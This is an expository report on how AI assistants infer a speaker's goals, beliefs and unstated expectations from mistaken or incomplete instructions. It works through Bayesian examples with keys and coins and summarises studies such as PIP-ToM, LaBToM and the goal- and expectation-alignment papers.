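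Part of the reason is that people vary. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the participants in the teaching condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified. A mixed model predicted people's behaviour much better, but giving it to the robot didn't improve the robot's inferences.

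They also prove that a model can be better at predicting behaviour yet worse at inferring goals. Their example can be adapted to keys. Suppose three speakers wanted gold, of whom two said "the red key" and one said "a key". Six others wanted silver, of whom four said "the blue key" and two said "a key". One model matches these frequencies exactly. A second differs only in wrongly predicting that silver-seekers say "a key" two thirds of the time. With equal priors, when a speaker says "a key", the accurate model gives each goal a probability of 1/2, while the inaccurate one gives silver 2/3. The inaccurate model's answer is correct for this group, since two of the three people who said "a key" wanted silver.

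The inaccurate model does better because its error cancels an error in the prior, which gave silver and gold equal probability even though silver was twice as common in the records. With the right prior, the accurate model would also have reached 2/3. The example is a good reason to test an assistant on the goals it infers as well as the behaviour it predicts, but it is not an argument for inaccurate models in general.

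The mushroom experiment gives less support to simple listeners, because pragmatic listeners earned more by treating instructions as evidence. A simple model is a good choice when the sophisticated one depends on behaviour that people don't reliably show, but a poor one if it discards most of what the speaker said.

When an instruction is mistaken, the main advantage of a simple assistant is that it does less. A literal follower brings the blue key and stops, while an assistant that is 95% sure the speaker's goal is silver brings the same key and may then unlock the silver room.

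### Options the speaker never considered

A person can also choose badly because they overlooked something better. Freedman and colleagues describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

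The error enters through the set of options in the Boltzmann formula. If the robot uses the wrong set, it makes the wrong comparison. (The speaker with the mixed-up locks is a different case, because they know that both keys are available and are wrong about which one they need.)

Freedman and colleagues simulated people showing a robot routes through grids with a goal and patches of lava. The person picked the best route from one set of options, and the robot interpreted it as if it had been chosen from another. The researchers tried 24 pairs of sets for each kind of mismatch. The table shows the average regret, which is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. A negative figure means the mistake helped.

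| Options the robot assumes | Could the person choose the best route? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's, and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's, and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's, and more | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the person's, and others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the typical mismatch did no harm. The first two rows cancel out because they are the same except that the sets are swapped. The average in the last row is high because of a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7.

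The robot can infer the opposite of the truth when the person has only bad routes to choose from and picks the least bad. This happens if the robot's set of possible routes leaves out the even worse route that the person rejected and includes shorter and safer ones that the person didn't have. The chosen route then looks like the worst available, so the robot infers that the person likes long walks and lava.

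Most of these sets were random, but one test used a plausible human bias, in which the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. A route that never reached the goal would have avoided the lava. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected that route, and the robot's regret was 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming too many options, since that makes the disasters in the last row less likely. This wouldn't help the shopper, because the robot already assumes more options than the shopper saw, and the best one is among those the shopper missed, as in the fourth row. They also suggest that the robot could ask the person which options they had in mind. In the supermarket, it would only need to ask whether the shopper had seen the cheaper packet.

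## Can an assistant infer the speaker's beliefs and goals together?

An assistant can infer beliefs and goals together by considering them in pairs. In the coin example, it would compare four kinds of speaker instead of two, since a speaker who wants silver or gold could either be right about the locks or have them swapped. CLIPS already has most of what this comparison needs. The main change is to the state from which the modelled speaker plans.

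### Planning from a believed state

Let b be the state of the world as the speaker believes it to be. For each pair of goal and belief, the assistant works out the plan that would make sense if b were true, then checks how well it explains the speaker's words and actions:

P(g, b₁ | evidence) ∝ P(g) × P(b₁ | s₁) × Π [ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) × P(uₜ | bₜ, g) × P(hₜ | bₜ, g) ]

The last two terms now depend on bₜ, whereas in CLIPS they depend on the actual state, sₜ. The new term, P(b₁ | s₁), is the prior probability that a speaker in this situation starts with belief b₁. If the assistant is certain that b₁ matches s₁ and that the speaker sees every later change, the model reduces to CLIPS.

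The belief has a time subscript because speakers change their beliefs as they learn. Someone who opens the blue lock and finds silver will drop the belief that led them to open it.

Ruan and colleagues also describe belief inference as a posterior, with a prior over the beliefs that are plausible given what the user has observed and requested, but they don't implement it.

### The wrong key again

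Suppose there is a 0.3 prior chance that the speaker has the lock colours swapped, whichever coin they want. The other invented figures stay the same: a speaker asks for the key they think they need with probability 0.95, and for the other one with probability 0.05. Then:

P("blue" | silver) = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68

P("blue" | gold) = 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.32

If the two coins start out equally likely, the probability that the speaker wants silver is 68% after the request, compared with 95% if the assistant assumes the speaker is accurate. The speaker then takes a step towards the gold room, which, as before, has a probability of 0.8 if they want gold and 0.2 if they want silver. The table shows how the probabilities change.

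| Kind of speaker | Before | After the request | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants silver, locks right | 35% | 66.5% | 33.9% |
| Wants silver, locks swapped | 15% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Wants gold, locks right | 35% | 3.5% | 7.1% |
| Wants gold, locks swapped | 15% | 28.5% | 58.2% |

Gold is now the likelier goal, at 65%, and there is a 59% chance that the speaker is mistaken. Given the same evidence, the accurate-speaker version still had silver at 83%. The red key now has the lower expected number of steps, 13.5 against 16.5 for the blue one. (This assumes that the speaker would use the red key. Someone who is sure that the lock is blue might hand it back.)

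The extended model also handles repeated requests better. If the speaker now asks for the blue key again, the probability that they want gold falls only from 65% to 63%, whereas in the version that assumes an accurate speaker, a second request at this point raised the probability of silver to 98.9%. A speaker who mistakenly believes the locks are swapped will repeat the request as reliably as one who wants silver, so the assistant learns very little from hearing it again.

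### Why the request can't settle the matter

After the request, the assistant assigns a combined probability of 95% to two kinds of speaker: one who wants silver and is right about the locks, and one who wants gold and has the locks swapped. Both would make the same request, so the assistant has to divide the 95% between them in their original ratio of 7 to 3.

If m is the prior chance of a mix-up, then with equal priors for the coins:

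P(silver | "blue") = 0.95 − 0.9 × m

At m = 0.5, this comes to 0.5, so the request gives no evidence about the goal, however clearly the speaker makes it. The request also doesn't show whether the speaker is mistaken. In the table above, the chance of a mix-up was 30% both before and after the request.

The assistant therefore needs other evidence about the speaker's goal or belief, and learning about either helps it infer the other. If it had initially thought the speaker was 90% likely to want gold, the request for the blue key would have raised its estimate of the chance of a mix-up from 30% to 72%.

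### What the speaker has seen

The most direct evidence about a belief is often what the person had a chance to see. If the speaker checked both locks a minute ago, the assistant might set the chance of a mix-up at 2%, and the probability of silver after the request would be 93%. If someone swapped the locks while the speaker was out of the room, the assistant might set the chance of a mix-up at 90%, and the probability of silver after the same request would be 14%.

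Psychologists put people in a similar position with a test called the Sefo task. An experimenter puts two unfamiliar objects in separate boxes and leaves. A second person swaps the objects. The experimenter comes back, points to one box, says there is a "Sefo" in it and asks for the Sefo. If she didn't see the swap, she probably wants the object now in the other box. In *Actions do not speak louder than words*, Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues (2020) showed 48 adults a video of this, and most said they would hand over the object from the other box.

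Children found it much harder. In an earlier study, 17-month-olds had usually chosen the other box, but when Wenzel and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, the infants chose at chance. All 24 children aged about four took the object from the box the experimenter pointed to. They did better, though still only at chance, when asked directly what the experimenter believed. Wenzel and colleagues suggest that young children find it hard not to follow a pointing finger.

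Rubio-Fernandez, Southgate and Király (2021), in *Pragmatics for infants*, argue that some of the failures came from the wording. In one version, the experimenter pointed to a box and said, "I want to play with this!" She might have wanted whatever was in the box, in which case her false belief about its contents didn't matter. However, children also failed in versions that used wording from the original study. Wording matters for assistants too. A speaker who asks for "the key to the gold room" may be wrong about the lock colours, but the request is still correct.

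Evidence about what someone saw can also arrive late. *Can 18-Month-Olds Revise Attributed Beliefs?* discusses another version of the task, in which the experimenter stays in the room wearing sunglasses during the swap, and the child learns only afterwards that the lenses were opaque. To handle this, an assistant would have to keep a record of events and reassess what the speaker could have known.

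*Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes PIP-ToM, a system that keeps such a record for each person. The record lists what the person saw, did, said and heard, and the source of each item. To decide what someone believes, the system uses only the events in that person's record. It then raises or lowers the scores that an existing inverse-planning method gives to each possible answer.

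To test the record, Liao and colleagues used 50 stories in which a character sees an object in one place and someone then moves it. The character sees the move in some versions but not in others. When the character missed it, PIP-ToM identified the character's belief correctly 99% of the time. Without the separate records, it did so only 22% of the time, although it always identified the object's real location correctly. In all 78 of its errors, it gave the real location as the character's belief. In effect, it made the accurate-speaker assumption, even though it had no rule that people are always right.

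That test used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The records may matter less with later models. On a broader set of 200 story questions, GPT-4o scored 50% without PIP-ToM, while the newer GPT-5.4 scored 87%. PIP-ToM raised both to about 95%.

Such records are less useful when the speaker has seen the truth and forgotten it. If the speaker in the coin example looked at both locks and later mixed them up, the record would still show that they had seen the right colours. PIP-ToM is also given a list of events, whereas an assistant in a real room would have to detect for itself who was looking at what.

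### What the speaker does

The step towards the gold room was useful evidence of the speaker's goal because it didn't depend on the disputed belief. A speaker who wants gold walks to the room where it is, whatever colour they think the lock is.

This changes if the speaker has the coins the wrong way round and thinks the gold is behind the blue lock. A speaker who wants gold will then ask for the blue key and walk to the blue lock, just like someone who wants silver. If the prior probability of this mistake is 30%, a step towards the blue lock raises the probability of silver only from 68% to 69% and leaves the probability of a mistake at 30%. The extended model doesn't identify the right goal, but it leaves the goal uncertain, whereas the version that assumes an accurate speaker gave silver a probability of 98.7%.

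A longer path usually reveals more about a person's beliefs and goals, especially if they have to search. Two studies have tested this with versions of Doors, Keys & Gems in which boxes hide some of the keys. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked 100 adults to watch a player and rate sentences such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1." Their program uses a language model to translate each sentence into a logical formula. It then infers the player's goal and the contents of the boxes from the player's moves, and adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of goal and contents in which the sentence is true. For instance, if the player needs a blue key but walks straight past box 1, they presumably don't think there is a blue key in it.

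Across 18 scenarios, the program's scores correlated at 0.92 with people's average ratings of beliefs and at 0.93 with their judgments of goals. But the player in this study always knows what is in every box and never has a false belief about them, so inferring the player's belief is the same as inferring what the boxes contain.

*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* removes that restriction. In its model, LaBToM, the player can be unsure or confidently wrong. A belief is a set of weights on the possible arrangements of keys, and the player drops an arrangement when an opened box rules it out. The calculation is much like the formula above, but has no term for what the player says.

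In one scenario, the player walks away from box 3, opens box 2, finds nothing and comes back towards box 3. At first, both people and LaBToM rate it as quite likely that the player believes box 3 is empty. When the player turns back, they lower their estimates that the player believes this now and that the player ever believed it, since the player may only have thought that box 2 was a better option.

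For the full experiment, 42 people wrote sentences about players in 20 scenarios, and another 198 rated a selection of them. LaBToM's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the average ratings, or 0.81 when the researchers corrected its translations. A version that assumed the player always knew where the keys were had a correlation of only 0.10. Some drop was inevitable because the researchers had deliberately included ignorant and overconfident players, but a drop this large makes the simpler version almost useless for such people. However, the researchers tuned LaBToM to the same ratings, for example by choosing how probable something must seem to a player before the player counts as believing it. When they instead chose these thresholds to make the fit as bad as possible, within a limited range, the correlation was still 0.71.

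LaBToM's estimates differed most from people's judgments about what the player knew at the start, where the correlation was only 0.31. The model counts any true belief as knowledge. People also seem to require a reason for the belief, so they tend to say that a player who walks confidently towards an unopened box doesn't know what is in it.

Both programs observe a player who says nothing, and interpret sentences that other people have written about the player's beliefs. Neither program helps the player. They are good evidence that a program can infer beliefs from actions, but they don't test how a false belief affects a request.

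Other researchers have built robots that do act on beliefs they infer from behaviour. *MindPower* (2025), a benchmark for such robots, includes 390 examples of correcting a false belief. In an example from *MindHelper* (2026), a man can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, so the robot takes it out of the refrigerator and gives it to him. A failed search is strong evidence of a false belief, but the robot gets that evidence only after the person has acted on the belief.

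### What the speaker says next

A speaker can also reveal a belief by describing the world. Suppose the speaker asks for the blue key and then adds, "The blue lock is on the gold room." Suppose also that people who believe this are 50 times as likely to say it as people who don't, whichever coin they want. The probability that the speaker has mixed up the locks then rises from 30% to 96%. The probability that they want the gold coin rises from 32% to 91%, even though the added sentence only describes the locks.

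To use the remark this way, the assistant has to record it as something the speaker said. If it recorded the remark as a fact, it would be wrong about the locks, and if it discarded the remark because it can see that the lock is red, it would lose its best clue to the goal.

PIP-ToM makes this distinction for everything people say. In Liao and colleagues' example, Jessica tells Kevin to look for a magazine in the bedroom cabinet, but he finds nothing there. She made an honest mistake if she thought the magazine was in the cabinet, but was probably misleading him if she thought it was on the table. Before judging her intention, the system therefore compares what she said with what she had seen. Removing the part of PIP-ToM that matches evidence to each kind of question lowered its accuracy on questions about social intentions from 84% to 68%.

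A remark can also be hard to interpret without knowing what the speaker believes. *Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) gives the example of someone asking "Can you open the window?" in a room where the window handle is broken. If the speaker doesn't know about the handle, this is a request, and the listener should explain that the window won't open. If both people know about it, and each knows that the other does, the speaker is probably asking whether the window will open anyway.

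The coin speaker may also never mention the locks. People have little reason to bring up what they feel sure of, so an assistant that waits for a revealing remark could wait a long time.

### Where the prior comes from

When there is little other evidence, the answer depends heavily on the prior chance of a mistake. The next table shows the calculation for the swapped locks with different priors.

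| Prior chance of a mix-up | Silver after the request | Gold after the request and one step | Mix-up after the request and one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 17% | 0% |
| 10% | 86% | 39% | 27% |
| 30% | 68% | 65% | 59% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 77% |

After one step, the assistant should fetch the red key if the prior is above one in six and the blue key if it is below. Nobody could estimate the prior that precisely for a particular speaker and pair of locks. An assistant could count how often its user turns out to be wrong, but someone who often forgets colours may be very reliable about train times.

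The belief studies offer little help here. Ying and colleagues' 2024 program fitted people's ratings better when it gave every sentence an even chance of being true beforehand than when it gave every arrangement of keys an equal chance (a correlation of 0.92 compared with 0.86). People seemed to be rating how strongly the player's behaviour supported a sentence, and gave a middling score when there was no evidence either way. They could do this without knowing how common the mistake is, but an assistant also needs to know that to pick a key.

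The prior should at least favour beliefs close to the truth, as Reddy and colleagues assumed in their work on vehicle control. A speaker is more likely to have mixed up two locks than to think there are no locks at all. This rule could be wrong for an experienced person in a place that has recently changed, because their beliefs about it may be detailed, confident and out of date.

### The cost of more beliefs

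The coin example has two goals and two beliefs, so the assistant has four pairs to check. The number grows quickly in larger problems. Four rooms with locks of different colours allow 24 ways of matching locks to rooms, and six rooms allow 720. CLIPS compares 16 combinations of goals and cost schemes in its grid puzzle. With 24 possible beliefs about the locks, it would have to compare 384 combinations and plan from each of the 24 believed states.

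Allowing for people's uncertainty adds more combinations to check. LaBToM represents a belief by distributing three equal weights among the possible arrangements of keys. With nine arrangements there are 165 ways to do this, so with four goals the program has 4 × 9 × 165 = 5,940 combinations to check. That was the largest number in the experiment, and checking them took up to 20 seconds per player action. With 100 arrangements there would be almost 69 million combinations. At the same speed, the program would need more than two and a half days per action.

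LaBToM saves computation by calculating the shortest path from each state once and reusing it for every belief that includes that state. An assistant that can see the whole room also doesn't have to infer the actual state. For larger problems, the researchers suggest sampling combinations instead of checking them all, as sequential inverse plan search does with goals.

Another approach is to train a model to make the inference directly. According to Liao and colleagues, *MindZero* (2026) uses a planner's estimates of how likely each action is as a training signal, so that the trained model can infer mental states in one pass. In one of its tests, a helper watches a person and infers which two coloured blocks they want to put together. The helper needs to be quick because late help is of little use, but if it guesses too early, it may work towards the wrong goal before correcting its guess.

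The number of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) that PIP-ToM uses varies with the task. With GPT-4o, it used about 19,000 tokens per question about social interactions, compared with 13,600 for AutoToM, an earlier method. On questions about people searching for household objects, it used 7,000, compared with AutoToM's 8,000. Longer histories and more people would make its records larger.

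Considering more possible beliefs also makes the evidence less decisive. Suppose the assistant divides the 0.3 chance of a mistake equally between swapped lock colours and swapped coins. After the speaker asks for the blue key and steps towards the gold room, the probability that they want gold is then 55% instead of 65%, because a speaker who wanted gold but had the coins mixed up would usually have walked the other way. If the assistant left out the swapped coins, it would be more confident, but it would misread any speaker who had made that mistake.

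An assistant could keep the list manageable by including only beliefs that would change what the speaker asks for. In the coin example, these include beliefs about the locks, the coins and what the assistant can do, but not about the colour of the walls.

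## What goals go unsaid when the speaker misjudges the assistant?

A speaker who expects the assistant to do a job in a particular way may not spell out everything they want. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, give the example of someone who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot uses the quickest method and pays immediately from the current account, which empties the account and triggers overdraft fees.

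Besides wanting the rent paid, the customer wanted to pay by card and at the end of the month. They had no reason to mention this, because the plan they expected would have met both goals. Their false belief led them to ask for too little, whereas in the coin example a false belief led the speaker to ask for the wrong thing.

If the chatbot asked "Is that all you want?", the customer would probably say yes. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) point out that someone ordering tea would never think to say it should contain water, because they can't imagine making it any other way. They could easily answer a question about water, so the assistant's difficulty is knowing what to ask.

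### Working back from the expected result

Mechergui and Sreedharan use two planning models. One describes the assistant and its situation as they are, and the other describes them as the speaker believes them to be. A planning model lists the facts that can be true or false, which of them are true at the start, and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, and makes some facts true and others false.

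Let G be the goal the speaker states and G* the whole goal. For a sequence of actions π, let T(π) be the set of facts that would be true afterwards in the real world, and T′(π) the set the speaker would expect. The stated goal is misaligned if there is some π for which:

T(π) ⊇ G but T(π) ⊉ G*

The sign ⊇ means "contains everything in". The definition therefore covers cases where the assistant could do everything the speaker asked and still fail to give them what they want. For example, it could pay the rent at once from the current account. The definition is broad because one such plan is enough, even if the assistant would never choose it. It also doesn't depend on the speaker's beliefs, so it includes people who simply forgot to say something.

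The beliefs matter when the assistant tries to recover G*. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the speaker also provides a plan, π′, which the speaker thinks would achieve the whole goal. Therefore:

G ⊆ G* ⊆ T′(π′)

The end state the speaker expects must include everything they want. Suppose the customer expects five facts to be true at the end: the rent is paid, the payment is on the card, it goes out at the end of the month, the current account is not overdrawn, and the bank has sent a confirmation email. The customer stated the first, so any combination of the other four could complete the goal, which gives 16 possibilities. The model must include "not overdrawn" as a separate fact, or the assistant won't know to preserve it.

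If the assistant can bring about the whole expected end state, it does so without asking. The customer may not care about the email, but sending it does no harm. If the assistant can't bring about the whole state, it asks about one fact at a time. It stops when it has a plan that achieves every fact the speaker has confirmed and every fact it hasn't yet asked about, or when the speaker insists on something it can't do.

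In the main example, the speaker asks a household robot for tea and tells it to fetch a ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb up, take the good tea leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders. If the speaker had only asked for tea, the robot would have used the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. From the instructions, it can infer that the speaker expects tea made from good leaves and expects the robot to have used a ladder. It then has to find out whether the ladder matters.

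To help decide which question to ask first, the robot considers how well each fact f would explain the length of the speaker's plan:

P(f is in G*) ∝ exp(−β × |cost of π′ − cost of the best plan for G and f|)

The robot calculates both costs in the speaker's model. Suppose the speaker's plan takes five actions, while making tea from the nearest leaves takes two. If the good leaves are part of the goal, all five actions are necessary, so the difference is zero and the weight is 1. Any tea contains water, so adding water to the goal instead leaves a difference of three actions and a weight of only 0.05 at β = 1. The speaker certainly wants water, but the low weight does little harm because the robot keeps every expected fact in its plan until the speaker says that fact doesn't matter.

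Over ten runs of this example, the robot asked 4.2 questions on average. The ladder was the only thing it couldn't manage, so one question about it would have been enough.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested the method on 25 standard planning problems. They removed one fact from each stated goal and gave the simulated speaker a mistaken model in which actions had fewer preconditions and fewer side effects. In 13 problems, the assistant could achieve everything the speaker expected and asked nothing. In the other 12, it asked about 10 of 16 possible questions on average. In one problem it asked 29, which is more than most people would answer about one request.

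### From goals to rewards

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) applies the same approach to reward functions. In its opening example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, but the supervisor who writes the reward function has mixed them up.

The supervisor expects the agent to visit some states and avoid others. They accept a reward function if every behaviour they think it could produce meets those expectations. The reward function is misspecified if at least one behaviour that maximises it in the real world fails to meet them.

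Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that there may be no reward function that works in practice and that the supervisor would accept. The supervisor would accept only a reward function that favours the switch they wrongly think is safe. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense to look for a single true reward function, as inverse reward design does.

Their proof depends on the agent being unable to do anything after pressing a switch, so that it can earn a reward only for the press itself. If the supervisor could reward the agent for arriving in the safe state, the same reward function would work in both models. The example is therefore a better argument against rewarding actions than against rewarding outcomes.

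To recover the supervisor's expectations, the assistant first works out which plans earn the most reward in the supervisor's model. The supervisor was happy with all of these plans, so any forbidden state must be one that none of them visits, and any required state must be one that they all visit. The assistant then looks for a plan that visits every state that may be required and no state that may be forbidden. If it can't find one, it asks about particular states. In the switch example, the safe state may be required and the unsafe one may be forbidden, so the assistant presses the other switch without asking.

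The researchers tested this on five kinds of grid, ranging from 3 by 3 to 12 by 12 squares. In one kind, the simulated person didn't know about a moving walkway that the robot could use. Depending on the kind and size of grid, the method asked an average of 1.4 to about 14 questions and took an average of 3 seconds to nearly 4 minutes. A modified version of inverse reward design, which couldn't ask questions, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The new method violated none, but its design guarantees this as long as it has the person's exact model and receives truthful answers.

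### Can language models find the missing goals?

Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models could do this kind of reasoning. They generated 500 planning problems, 100 in each of five domains, such as stacking blocks (Blocksworld) and operating planetary rovers (Rovers). Each full goal contained two to six facts, and the assistant's copy left out at least one. They also added two to four false facts to the speaker's beliefs about the starting situation, chosen so that the speaker's plan was too short and wouldn't work in reality.

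The simulated speaker and the assistant had the same description of what the assistant's actions do, so the speaker was wrong only about the state of the world, the kind of error discussed in the previous chapter.

The language models received both versions of the problem, the speaker's plan and the assistant's incomplete goal, but not the full goal. In the first experiment, they had to name the full goal straight away. In the second, they first wrote questions, which another language model answered on the speaker's behalf. The table shows how often two open models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-27B, named the full goal with nothing missing or extra. The other models often ran out of time or space.

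| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, with questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking questions helped Gemma a great deal in Blocksworld and made little difference elsewhere. Qwen did worse in four of the five domains. Its largest drop, from 52% to 37% in Rovers, amounts to about ten problems, because it completed only about 65 of the 100.

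The effect also depended on the wording of the final prompt. A second wording told the models that the stated goal was incomplete and that parts of the full goal might be unachievable. With this wording, asking questions improved Gemma's results in all five domains and Qwen's in three. The first wording still gave better results overall when the models asked nothing.

The models identified individual hidden facts more often than complete goals. Without questions and with the first wording, Gemma identified 30% to 49% of the hidden facts and Qwen identified 44% to 75%, depending on the domain.

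### Goals that nobody had

An answer could also be wrong because it included extra goals. In Rovers, the share of Qwen's answers with extra goals rose from 5% without questions to 34% with them, while the share of hidden facts it found fell only from 75% to 70%, so the extra goals probably explain most of its decline. In Blocksworld, Gemma also added extra goals more often with questions (38% of answers, up from 19%), but it found twice as many hidden facts, so it still did better overall.

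Sikes and Sreedharan don't establish why the answers had this effect. One possibility is that the simulated speaker often explained why the plan contained certain actions, and the models treated those explanations as further goals.

How much an extra goal matters depends on what it is. The method in *Goal Alignment* deliberately achieves more than the speaker may want, which counts as success there but would be wrong in the 2026 test. An unnecessary confirmation email is harmless, but an assistant that wrongly decides the customer also wants to pay next month's rent could empty the account again. The test doesn't distinguish between these cases. Sikes and Sreedharan didn't run the 2024 method on their problems, so we can't tell how much better a planning program would have done with the same information.

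### A simulated speaker

A version of DeepSeek-R1 played the speaker. It was given only the full goal and the questions, not the plan or either version of the starting situation, so it had no false belief to reveal. If a model asked why the plan included an impossible action, DeepSeek-R1 had to guess.

This made the task too easy in some ways, because the simulated speaker often listed every fact in the goal and the other model only had to copy the list. But it also made the task harder, because some answers were false or confused. One included the sentence "The goal list provided in the problem file is exhaustive," which would lead an assistant to stop looking for missing goals.

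Simulated users have similar problems elsewhere. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customer in customer-service tasks, a role usually given to language models. The simulated users tended to be too cooperative and to give all their information at the start, which made the assistants look more successful than they were with people. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), an assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

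Real customers would probably volunteer less information than DeepSeek did, which could reduce the benefit of asking. They would also be less likely to misstate their own goals, which could reduce the harm. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

### What the assistant needs to know first

All three studies give the assistant the speaker's model of the situation. This is a large assumption, because the assistant asks only about what that model predicts. If the bank wrongly thinks the customer expects a payment from the current account, "paid by card" won't be among the candidate facts, and the chatbot will never ask about it.

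The two 2024 methods also have different requirements. *Goal Alignment* requires the speaker's plan, which can reveal much of the goal. A customer who says "schedule it on my card for the end of the month" has left little unsaid. *Expectation Alignment* doesn't need a plan, but it assumes that the speaker specified enough for the assistant they imagine. That assumption holds for a customer who thinks the chatbot always pays by card, but not for a tea drinker who knows about the poor leaves and forgot to rule them out.

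In *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024) give the example of someone who asks a greenhouse robot to water the plants, expecting it to use a watering can and not knowing that it can also use a hose. The robot sprays the heat lamps, which shatter and start a fire. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan assume that the assistant knows the speaker's model of it. They defend this assumption by arguing that a designer can learn the model once and reuse it for many tasks, that groups of people may share a model, and that people who have used an earlier version of a robot tend to expect the new one to work the same way.

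They propose changing the surroundings in advance, for instance by removing the hose. They don't need to know which plan the person has in mind, because they calculate the largest and smallest possible differences between the result the person expects and the one the robot produces. If the largest difference is zero, the robot's result will match the person's expectation under any plan. But the calculation includes plans that nobody would consider, so it can lead to more changes than necessary, and it still requires the person's model.

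An assistant could try to learn that model. In simulations, Reddy and colleagues inferred a user's mistaken beliefs and used them to recover accurate rewards from the user's misguided demonstrations. But their method needs tasks with known goals, and a bank rarely has a record of what its customers actually wanted.

A simpler option is to learn which actions people can make sense of. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a method in which people label the purpose of each action in a plan, and a program learns to predict the labels. The more actions without a label, the stranger the plan will seem. The chatbot could use this to predict that emptying the current account would surprise the customer, but not to work out that the customer expected to pay by card.

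Chat records give some evidence of what people wrongly expect. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) examined 11,429 conversations about Python programming from 2023 and 2024. In 450 of them (about 4%), the user seemed to assume that the assistant had an ability it lacked, such as browsing the web, running code or remembering earlier sessions. They looked for only eight kinds of misconception, so the true figure may be higher, although some users may just have been testing the assistant. The idea of a shared model gets some support from the fact that so many fell into a few recognisable kinds. But such a model goes out of date quickly, since an assistant that can't run code this year may be able to next year. The study also provides little evidence about underestimates, which rarely show up in requests.

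Without the speaker's model or plan, the assistant has to guess from the request alone. In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with 12,000 real conversations. The paper is unrelated to the 2024 framework despite its title. They used people's follow-up messages to work out what those people had wanted from the first reply, and found about three expectations per conversation. The older models they tested missed many of these expectations, even with up to ten guesses. Some may have been impossible to predict, because people can discover what they want by seeing a reply that lacks it.

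Some people may not have a definite plan. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of people trying out AI agents, participants generally didn't know what to expect when they sent a prompt, and formed their ideas of what the agents could do by watching the results. The assistant can't infer such a user's missing goals from the end state they expect, because they have no clear one in mind.

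## When should the assistant obey, reinterpret, correct or ask?

An assistant that suspects an instruction is mistaken can follow it literally, act on the goal it has inferred, correct what the speaker seems to have wrong, or ask a question. In the coin example, it could bring the blue key as requested, bring the red key because it thinks the speaker wants the gold coin, say "The gold room has a red lock", or ask "Which coin do you want?"

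We can compare these options by their expected waste, the average number of steps lost compared with fetching the right key straight away. Fetching the wrong key wastes 10 steps. We assume that a correction or a question takes 2 steps, including the reply, and that the speaker believes corrections and answers questions honestly. The table uses the probabilities from the chapter on inferring beliefs, for a speaker who has asked for the blue key and taken one step towards the gold room.

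| Prior chance of a mix-up | Blue key | Red key | Correct or ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7 | 8.3 | 2 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 6.1 | 2 |
| 30% | 6.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 50% | 8.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The 0% row shows the accurate-speaker model. In that row, the blue key's expected waste of 1.7 is less than the penalty for asking a question, so the assistant doesn't ask. At 30%, even the best key has an expected waste of 3.5, so the assistant should speak before acting. If the speaker repeats the request, the best key's expected waste falls to 0.1 in the accurate-speaker model and rises to 3.7 in the 30% model.

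Speaking also protects the assistant against a bad prior. If it assumes a 30% chance of a mix-up when the real figure is 10%, it will bring the red key and waste 6.1 steps on average, where the blue key would have wasted 3.9. In every row of the table, an assistant that asks wastes at most 0.3 steps more than one that brings the best key. But if an exchange counted as 4 steps, it would never be the best choice in the table.

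A correction and a question carry the same penalty here, but only the correction fixes the speaker's mistaken belief. If the assistant asks about the goal and the speaker answers "gold", the assistant knows to fetch the red key, but the speaker still thinks the lock is blue and may hand the key back. After a correction, the speaker knows which key to ask for, and the assistant can infer the goal from the next request.

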